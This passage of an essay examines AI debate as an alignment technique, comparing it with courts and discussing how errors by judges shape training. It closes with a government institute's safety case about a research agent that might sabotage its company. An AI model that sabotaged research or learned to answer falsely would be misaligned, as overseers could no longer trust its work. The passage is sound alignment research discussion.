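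Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell probably gave the best reply in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), arguing that only experiments can resolve uncertainties about human reasoning and bias. If so, the case for AI debate doesn't need the analogy with courts. Developers can test people on debates with known answers, pick the best judges and avoid the kinds of question those judges get wrong. A court, by contrast, has to decide nearly every case that comes before it, with whatever jury it has.

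This reply is weaker for questions that nobody can answer independently, and developers need debate most for those questions. A judge who does well on maths problems may do badly on a question about values or about a plan whose effects won't appear for years. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that their judge and debaters were similar models, whereas a person supervising a much more capable AI might fail in quite different ways. They add that the comparison would be realistic if developers used each generation of models to judge the next.

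A court needs the right verdict in each case, while AI training can tolerate some wrong ones. The objection that courts have failed despite centuries of practice and many safeguards therefore applies less to AI debate. If a judge is wrong in a random 20% of debates, an honest debater still wins the other 80%, and training still favours honesty. But if the judge is always wrong about one kind of question, training teaches the model to answer those questions falsely, however rare they are.

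*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument that the agent is safe depends on four claims: it has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it won't become much less honest once in use, and the company can tolerate a few errors. Evidence from courts bears mainly on the second claim. The first requires the agent to try a wide enough range of arguments during training, because it would never learn whether the arguments it avoided could win. The sketch treats this as an unsolved problem.
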